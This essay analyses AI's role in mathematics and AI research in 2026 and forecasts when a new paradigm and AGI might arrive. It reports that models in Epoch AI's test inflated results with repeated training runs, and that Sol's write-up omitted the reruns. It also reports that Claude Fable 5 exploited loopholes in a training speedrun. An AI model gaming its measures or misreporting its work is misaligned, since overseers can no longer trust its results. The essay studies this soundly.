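One of these problems concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about yes-or-no choices. A school making a timetable might have rules such as "chemistry is on Monday, or biology isn't, or physics is." Each rule has three parts and holds if at least one of them is true. The task is to find out whether any set of choices satisfies all the rules. With n choices there are 2^n possible sets, so 100 choices give about 10^30 sets.

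Programmers had much better methods than trying every set, but in the worst case each added choice still multiplied the work by some factor above one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (summarized in Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*) was that no method could avoid this exponential growth.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that takes 2 to the power of some exponent steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of choices. If the exponent were √n, for example (the real one is more complicated), 10,000 choices would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those results are now unsupported.

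The discovery has no practical use yet, and work to develop it into something useful has hardly begun. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. He also confirmed that the statement OpenAI verified with the proof checker Lean expresses the intended result.

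According to Anthropic, its model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Even at $100 per million tokens, that much text would cost only $1,400, excluding the cost of training the model and of any failed attempts at other problems. The model also built on decades of human work, and the paper lists 92 references. The website that hosts the paper labels human understanding of the proof as "some parts", so people still had work to do after it was finished.

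Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis at about the same time, which suggests that luck wasn't the main reason they succeeded. Once models became good enough, anyone who had one may have been able to find the idea. But nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

Other results needed more computing or more human direction. Quanta Magazine reported in September that mathematicians at OpenAI had directed 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The agents took 88 hours, according to The Next Web. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, disagree about how the project began, so it is hard to know how much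 the result depended on other people's earlier work.

In November, OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations and no fewer, as Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The best earlier methods had an exponent of about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

An AI proof can be important without containing a deep new idea. After an OpenAI model disproved a different conjecture, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known tools in an area where they seem not to have been applied before. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, thought people had probably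 made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true.

If she is right, the field was held up because nobody had looked in an unpopular direction. A company can shorten that kind of delay by assigning a few AI agents to each unpopular possibility, which would cost much less than persuading human experts to spend years on it. Ideas that require entirely new concepts may be harder to find this way.

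### Tests on AI research itself

To find out whether a training method is better, AI researchers have to train models with it and measure the results, because no proof checker can confirm it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do this work from start to finish.

The test used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published. In ordinary reinforcement learning for code, a model learns only from a score for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to use richer feedback, such as an error message. The model reassesses its attempt with the message included in its input, and training pushes it toward what it would have written with that message available.

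Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a better method from a paper neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for Sol's method slowing down training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

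Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method is useless but its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. The models' transcripts show that they recognized this problem and went ahead anyway. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A person would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

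Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. These models already had the idea, so they failed at developing it.

SDPO is a published success, so matching it is a harder test than the test's question suggests. Most human teams trying to improve training with 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not match it either. A result of 15% shows that the models couldn't reproduce one of the better human ideas of the year, but they might still be as useful as a typical researcher. Epoch AI could find out by giving the same task and chips to several researchers who haven't read the paper.

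*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), a study from Princeton's CRUX project, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished human projects, so no model could have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues had recorded their predictions before the runs, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

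Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers may prefer answers that resemble their own. The software around a model can also limit its performance. On an unrelated puzzle test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software stopped discarding its private reasoning and compressed older material instead of deleting it. But Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures when they repeated their experiment with a second model and different software, so a single bad setup probably doesn't explain them.

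Agents have done much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar success in research on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of AI agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and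 the scoring method. Their solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it may have fitted the small test better than the real problem.

Judging other people's ideas seems to be harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the model was probably only a little better than chance. Newer models didn't clearly do better when the test was repeated in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

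Anthropic's test of research judgment gave a more encouraging result. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, then showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had won 51% of the comparisons. However, Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, so the results are better evidence that models' judgment is improving than that it is superior to researchers' judgment.

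### What laboratories report about their own research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Ratings by AI models may be biased in AI's favor. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any of its real tasks. Anthropic plans to give access to its internal data to independent evaluators, who could check its ratings against the judgments of people who know the projects.

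The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role changed. If Claude's share of the decisions on many projects grew from 45% to 55%, the percentage of projects counted as led by Claude would jump even though the work had changed only slightly.

The share of work that Claude led also doesn't directly measure how much faster the staff worked. Suppose that work would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. The staff could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much as before. Claude's help with the remaining 74% would add to this, but the gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would have bothered with otherwise.

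OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent runtime for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At those prices, OpenAI's use of AI is similar in scale to a second payroll, but runtime doesn't show how much the agents accomplished. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required at least one human intervention.

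OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, though they had more chips too. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The British government's AI Security Institute describes the field similarly in its *Technical primer*, published on November 30. The institute says AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, but people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

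All these figures come from companies that choose what to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from January 2026, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The companies have released much more evidence since then, but they have not published a measurement of how much sooner they make discoveries by using AI.

### Why faster work brings a smaller gain in progress

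In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

People can easily overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, because it also changes what they choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends six hours on work that AI doesn't speed up and two hours using AI to make charts that would take 20 hours by hand. The same work would take 26 hours without AI, so AI seems to make her 3.25 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only four hours of her time, she has done the equivalent of ten hours' work in eight, a gain of 25%. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that people comparing their current work with and without AI might report being 3 to 20 times as fast, when the useful speedup in engineering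 at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times.

Progress speeds up by less than the staff do, because research also needs compute for experiments and because some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the effect with the same weights for labor and compute that Tadepalli used. If everyone works X times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, research on algorithms goes X^0.55 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which gives

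overall speedup = ⅓ + ⅔X^0.55.

| Speed of staff | Speed of algorithm research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | About 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |

The first row uses Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and the figure is probably higher with newer models. The results also depend heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and across that range a fourfold gain in staff speed would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

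Anthropic expected even less, saying that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean staff working about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks such a gain would far more than double progress. The two organizations may mean different things by productivity, or Anthropic may believe that a shortage of compute for experiments limits research much more than Redwood thinks it does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, sides with the lower estimates of staff productivity, partly because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

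The formula applies to people who work faster, but running more agents is closer to enlarging the team. Redwood Research considers a larger team much less useful than an equally large increase in speed, because its members have to coordinate and often can't start until someone else finishes.

### Does AI do best where checking is cheap?

A common explanation for the mixed results is that AI does best on tasks where it can easily check its answers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that, on such tasks, agents can often finish work that would take the best human experts months or years. They make serious mistakes, but they can detect what isn't working and try something else.

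The tests broadly fit this explanation.

| Task | How to check an answer | AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Run a proof checker | Success |
| Speeding up training code | Time it and run correctness tests | 52 times as fast; a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to reach 4 times |
| Reducing bad behavior in small models | Train a small model and measure it | Beat ideas from 28 researchers |
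| Inventing a training method | Make long, noisy training runs | At best 15% of the human gain |
| Writing an open-ended research paper | Ask experts | Two rejections |
| Choosing between research proposals | Ask experts, or carry out both | 60% agreement with experts |

But these tasks also differ in other ways, including the models tested and the quality of the human work used for comparison. A fairer experiment would change only how easily the model can check its work. Researchers could give the same model the same training problem several times, with the same time to think, but allow 1,000 small test runs in some attempts and ten in others. If results were much worse with fewer runs, easy checking would be a large part of the explanation.

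Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can verify answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. A computer can score those answers too, but a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, so the number of checks may matter as much as whether a check exists. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

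Even a check that is easy to run works only if it measures the right thing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a test of whether AI agents could reduce the time needed to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result but also exploited loopholes in the rules. A proof checker leaves few such loopholes if people have stated the theorem correctly, so it was useful that Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement.

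### Could AI check a new paradigm cheaply?

Some new paradigms would be easy to test. The transformer clearly beat the LSTM even in very small models, so an agent that had thought of it could have confirmed its value with very little compute. If the next paradigm has a similar advantage in small models, agents could try thousands of designs and find it much sooner than people would.

Neural networks in the 1980s would have failed such a check, and an agent that keeps only designs with better scores would reject a similar idea. Testing each design at several sizes would help, but each check would use more compute and give a less certain result.

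A new paradigm may also be good at something that existing tests don't measure. For example, an approach that lets a system keep learning while it is in use might look worse on tests that a model finishes in an hour. To test it fairly, someone would have to decide what the system should learn and how to score it over months, which is closer to choosing a research problem than to solving one.

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up progress a great deal without the judgment of a great researcher. Paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a good reason to expect shorter development times, but it is little evidence of how soon the next paradigm will arrive. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce a great researcher's judgment.

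Researchers could directly test whether AI can find a new paradigm. They would train a model only on material from before June 2017, when Google published the transformer, and give its agents enough chips for many small experiments. The agents would have to find a network design that predicts text better than an LSTM, without any hint about attention. Keeping later ideas out of the training examples would be difficult because developers now use newer models to write many of those examples. If the agents found the transformer or something equally good, that would be much stronger evidence that AI can shorten the wait for a new paradigm than any mathematical proof would be.

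## If a new paradigm is needed, how soon could it be found and built?

Many researchers agree on what today's models do badly, but not on whether fixing it requires more engineering or an idea that nobody has had. If an idea is missing, the date of AGI depends on how long it takes to find that idea and then to develop it. In October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes argued about how long development would take, and in May 2026 Scott Alexander tried to calculate how long it would take to find the idea.

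### What do researchers think is missing?

| Researcher | What is missing | Does it take a new idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Perhaps nothing fundamental | Probably not |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | Continual learning, reliable use of computers | Mostly years of hard engineering |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Continual learning, better memory, consistent reasoning | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
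| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Learning from few examples and applying it widely | Yes |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | World models | Yes |
| Richard Sutton, Oak Lab | Learning from its own experience while in use | Yes |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Something to combine with deep learning, such as explicit rules | Yes |

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected. He seems to doubt that continual learning is a real obstacle. According to *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a set of notes on the interview, he thinks broad pretraining and a context window of a million tokens (the text a model can take into account at once) already cover most of what people mean by learning on the job. A model could read a company's records before it starts work, while a new employee takes months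 to learn the company's habits. In another interview that month he called himself a skeptic about the need for continual learning, but added "we don't know yet".

Amodei's forecasts have tended to come too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026, a year after the deadline, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). At Davos in January 2026 he predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year (Fortune, 2026). With a month left, Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. He also predicted "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and the year's results in mathematics make that look less far-fetched.

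In December 2025, Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years off, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He has gained confidence partly because of progress in AI agents. News outlets disagree about his forecasts between those dates, as Kanchwala points out in *'It's Soon'*.

His forecast date has changed more than his list of missing abilities. He told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning and better memory, although he also saw plenty of room to improve known techniques. In April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. His forecast therefore leaves about three years to find up to two ideas, build them into a model and test it. That is much easier to believe if the ideas add to language models,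 as reasoning did in 2024, than if one of them replaces the transformer.

People who expect engineering to be enough don't always expect AGI sooner than people who think a new paradigm is needed. In October 2025 Karpathy considered the remaining problems solvable but guessed they would take about a decade. A month later Sutskever said that models generalize far worse than people and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to get a system that learns as well as a person, so his range started earlier than Karpathy's guess.

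LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can predict the physical world, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but argued that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how objects and people move. A fairer comparison would count the hours of driving that a model needs after learning from a vast amount of video.

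Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that the rest of the field is weird. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleagues have already developed. The two founders want a network with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

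LeCun and Sutton both say that language models lack something fundamental, but each believes he already has the main idea for fixing this. If either is right, the idea has been found and only needs to be developed. Sutskever may think the same about his undisclosed work. A long wait is most likely if the critics are right about language models but none of their alternatives works.

### Evidence that 2026 has overtaken

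Some of the skeptics' best evidence from 2025 is out of date. Bouchard argued that a rigorous test of human-like intelligence should include ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids. People could solve nearly all of the puzzles, while the best AI systems solved under 30%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

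Bouchard also suggested giving a model a video game it had never seen, and expected the model to fail. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to that proposal because it puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored below 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets a third challenge, which was to get a language model to make a new scientific discovery.

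A high score doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Bouchard cited François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and argues that companies fix each weakness in their models by paying people to write training examples for it. Scores would then rise without much change in general ability. OpenAI also keeps the designs of its frontier models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra improved because of more training or a new idea.

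The inability to learn during use is the gap that has changed least. A model that plays a new game very well will normally start the next session with the same weights it had before.

### Could AGI follow a new idea within seven years?

Bouchard thought a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years, and put the chance of AGI by any route in that time at well under 0.1%. Bouchard gave no number for the case in which someone finds the right idea soon. Byrnes objected to Bouchard's confidence. He thought 50% was a sensible starting point, and said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "under 20%".

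Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI either. He used them only as an example of how quickly an obscure approach can grow. Seven years after the first paper or two, researchers had posted about 40,000 papers on language models, and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

Bouchard replied that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. People who expected them to get there soon were predicting another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. This is a fair reply, and eight years have now passed. But the example can still show that seven years is enough for an enormous change, and Byrnes needed only that to cast doubt on "extremely unlikely".

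They also disagreed about how much today's software would help a new paradigm. Another participant compared Byrnes's argument to expecting the software behind Google searches to make language models easy. Byrnes answered that earlier software did help somewhat, because deep learning researchers would have made slower progress without the tools for distributed computing and storage that engineers built in the early 2010s. He also noted that people use JAX, a programming library popular in deep learning, for calculations unrelated to neural networks. Bouchard agreed that general-purpose tools would help but doubted that software written specifically for deep learning would. Existing software would therefore probably save more time in developing a new kind of neural network than in developing a paradigm that abandons neural networks.

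Bouchard's claim that unusual ideas can't get funding is less convincing now, because LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion within months of it. Tech Times calls the company one of the best-funded contrarian bets in AI, though a less famous researcher might still get no funding.

Compute could be a larger obstacle or hardly one at all. By a common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^27 over 30 years, which is twice what it took to train Grok 4. A commenter on Byrnes's work estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes far fewer, roughly 3×10^23, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same price, the higher figure would cost more than $600 million. A small company could test a brain-like system at full scale many times if the lower estimate is right, but a single attempt would require a frontier laboratory's budget if the higher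 one is.

### LeCun's and Sutton's own estimates

Bouchard thought the best guide was what researchers with new paradigms said about their own plans. LeCun and Sutton each published such a plan in 2022.

| Researcher | Plan | Estimate given in 2024 | Time from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* | "At least a decade and probably much more" to human-level AI | At least 12 years |
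| Sutton | *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* | A 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 | 25% within 8 years |

LeCun's estimate supports Bouchard, particularly because researchers tend to be optimistic about their own ideas. LeCun himself has advised people to distrust anyone, including him, who promises AGI in ten years. Sutton's estimate is harder to use because he may have meant only that scientists would understand the principles of intelligence, with years of building still to come. But if he meant something close to AGI, a 25% chance by 2030 is very different from "extremely unlikely", as Byrnes pointed out.

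Byrnes mainly objected to counting from 2022. There are many obscure research programs, some by people who have been publishing for decades. He agreed that an approach will usually take far longer than seven years from its first obscure paper, but he was talking about the time from its last obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough for everyone to notice.

The two were therefore partly answering different questions. Suppose someone publishes the key idea in 2010, a handful of people work on it until 2030, and it leads to AGI in 2032. Development would have taken 22 years, so Bouchard would be right that getting from conception to AGI takes much longer than seven years. But the public would have had two years' warning, as Byrnes expects. AGI could arrive by 2032 on this path only if the idea already exists.

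### Could the right approach stay obscure until the end?

Byrnes expects superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) to arrive within two years, and possibly at once, after a new approach first does anything that looks clearly relevant to AGI. He guesses getting from that point to superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of research. He also thinks training such a system could take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

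Byrnes argues from the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, repeats one structure with limited variation, and the same basic design has let people invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. He also thinks its early versions will look useless. Language models became useful quickly because they copy what people have written. A system that has to work everything out for itself would resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work in training AlphaZero went into reaching the level of a good human player, and going far beyond that took little more.

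But the brain's design may not be simple, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to add useful complications. A method that needs little compute should also be easy for many people to stumble on, and Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely arrive in one sudden jump. Language models, for example, improved for several years before ChatGPT, and anyone following the field could see it.

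Byrnes answered that some problems are simply hard, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. An Anthropic mathematician has since solved it with Claude. The example still supports his point that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a very long time. But it counts against his claim that language models will be no more than ordinary research tools, like a programming library, in the search for the next paradigm. If they can help solve a problem like that, they might shorten this search too.

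### Scott Alexander's calculation

In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important successor in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He counts modern deep learning as sixteen years old, which suggests sixteen more years for an advance of that size, with a 25% chance of one within five. He concludes that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that is no excuse for ignoring the possibility that it comes soon.

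These numbers follow from a simple assumption. Let a be the paradigm's age today and T the total time from its invention to its successor's. If we know nothing else, today is equally likely to be any point in that period, so a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within t years if T is no more than a + t, which is the same as a/T being at least a/(a + t). The probability is therefore

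P(t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

| Chance that a successor has arrived | Wait for the transformer's successor | Wait for deep learning's successor |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

The wait could be very long. The formula that gives a 25% chance within three years also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

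The calculation uses only the paradigm's age, so it can easily be far off. Alexander's own list of discoveries allows a rough check. In 1976, nine years after his date for the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given a 50% chance of a successor by 1985. Modern deep learning arrived in 2010, 25 years later than that. In 2013, three years after deep learning arrived, the formula would have given a 50% chance of a successor by 2016, and the transformer came out one year later than that, in 2017.

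The result also depends on which discovery we count from. Suppose Hassabis's breakthroughs are additions to language models, comparable to reasoning, which OpenAI put into a product about two years ago. Then a = 2, and the chance of another such advance within three years is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%.

Ideas may get harder to find, but Alexander argues that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. We can test this effect by measuring the paradigm's age in research done instead of years. If research keeps growing as AI publications did from 2013 to 2024, by about 9% a year, the 50% point falls from nine years to five. But that assumes the search for a successor has grown as fast as the whole field. If the number of people looking for one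 has stayed about the same, or if each idea takes more work than the last, the wait could be nine years or longer.

### Adding development time and a second paradigm

Alexander asks for a paradigm as important as the transformer, and then treats its arrival as roughly the arrival of AGI. But the transformer itself replaced an older design without producing AGI, and its successor might do the same. Suppose that AGI needs two new paradigms in a row. If paradigms arrive at random, and all we know about the average rate is that one came nine years ago and none since, the chance of two within t years is the square of the original formula:

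P₂(t) = (t/(a + t))².

He also assumes that development will be very quick. He argues that most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies could now give a new paradigm enough compute almost immediately because they have the data centers. This is partly right, but a frontier training run alone takes months, and a sensible laboratory would test the design at several smaller sizes first. Researchers also spent those five years learning how to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and a new kind of system might need a similar discovery. If development takes d years, we replace t with t − d in either formula, and the chance is zero until d years have passed.

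| Assumption | Chance of AGI by 2032 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new paradigm, no development time | 40% | 2029 | 2035 |
| One new paradigm, then five years of development | 10% | 2034 | 2040 |
| Two new paradigms, no development time | 16% | 2035 | 2048 |
| Two new paradigms, then five years of development | 1% | 2040 | 2053 |

If development takes five years, the chance by 2032 falls to a quarter of what it was. If it takes one year, the chance is still 36%, so Alexander's conclusion mostly holds. Bouchard's figure of less than 0.1% looks too low under any of these assumptions, though a single data point can't rule it out.

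Uncertainty about development time raises the chance of an early date. Suppose development is equally likely to take one year or ten. Using the average of 5.5 years gives about a 5% chance by 2032. Calculating the chance for each case separately and then averaging gives 18%, all of it from the one-year case. A forecaster torn between Byrnes and Bouchard should therefore average the probabilities that their estimates produce, rather than their numbers of years.

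The table also assumes that nobody has published the successor yet. If the right paper came out in 2023 and nobody recognized it, some of its development time has already passed.

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals, after which progress will resume where it left off. That could happen if one of those proposals is good enough. If none is, the companies will have to wait for a new idea. AI researchers have had to wait before. Expert systems ran into trouble in the late 1980s, and Sutton, in his interview with Sequoia Capital, described 2003 as still an "AI winter".

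### How to tell an engineering gap from a missing insight

Researchers could test which side is more likely to be right by teaching each new generation of models the same kinds of unfamiliar task and counting how many examples they need. Suppose a person needs 10 examples and today's best model needs 500. If the model's number halved every year as companies improved their training, models would match people in less than six years, and the gap would look like an engineering problem. If it stayed near 500 for several generations while compute kept growing, Sutskever's view would become much more likely.

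Amodei's claim about long context windows is also testable. A company could give an agent a real job for six months and compare it every week with a fresh copy that has read the same documents and the agent's notes. If the experienced agent does no better than the copy, and both do as well as a person with six months in the job, then continual learning isn't needed for that kind of work. If people keep getting better long after both agents have stopped improving, then reading is a poor substitute for learning. The test should include jobs that produce far more than a million tokens of experience, so that it can't all fit in the window.

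First scores on new benchmarks can help too, and they are more informative than later ones. Frontier models began below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and improved greatly within eight months, which could reflect fast general progress or intensive practice on one kind of puzzle. If models start close to human level on the next test of this type, before anyone has trained them for it, Chollet's objection will be much weaker. Another start near zero would suggest that models still need practice on tasks that people can do without it.

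Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious measure, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If a scaled-up transformer passed, it would be hard to argue that the design can't produce deep insights. A failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text exists from before 1911, so the model would be worse at everything.

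Testing the model on easier discoveries from the same years would make a failure to reach general relativity more informative. Max von Laue and his colleagues showed in 1912 that crystals diffract X-rays, and Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913. If the model could work out neither, it probably had too little training data. If it worked out both but never got near general relativity, even with much more compute, that would be better evidence that it lacked something scaling doesn't supply.
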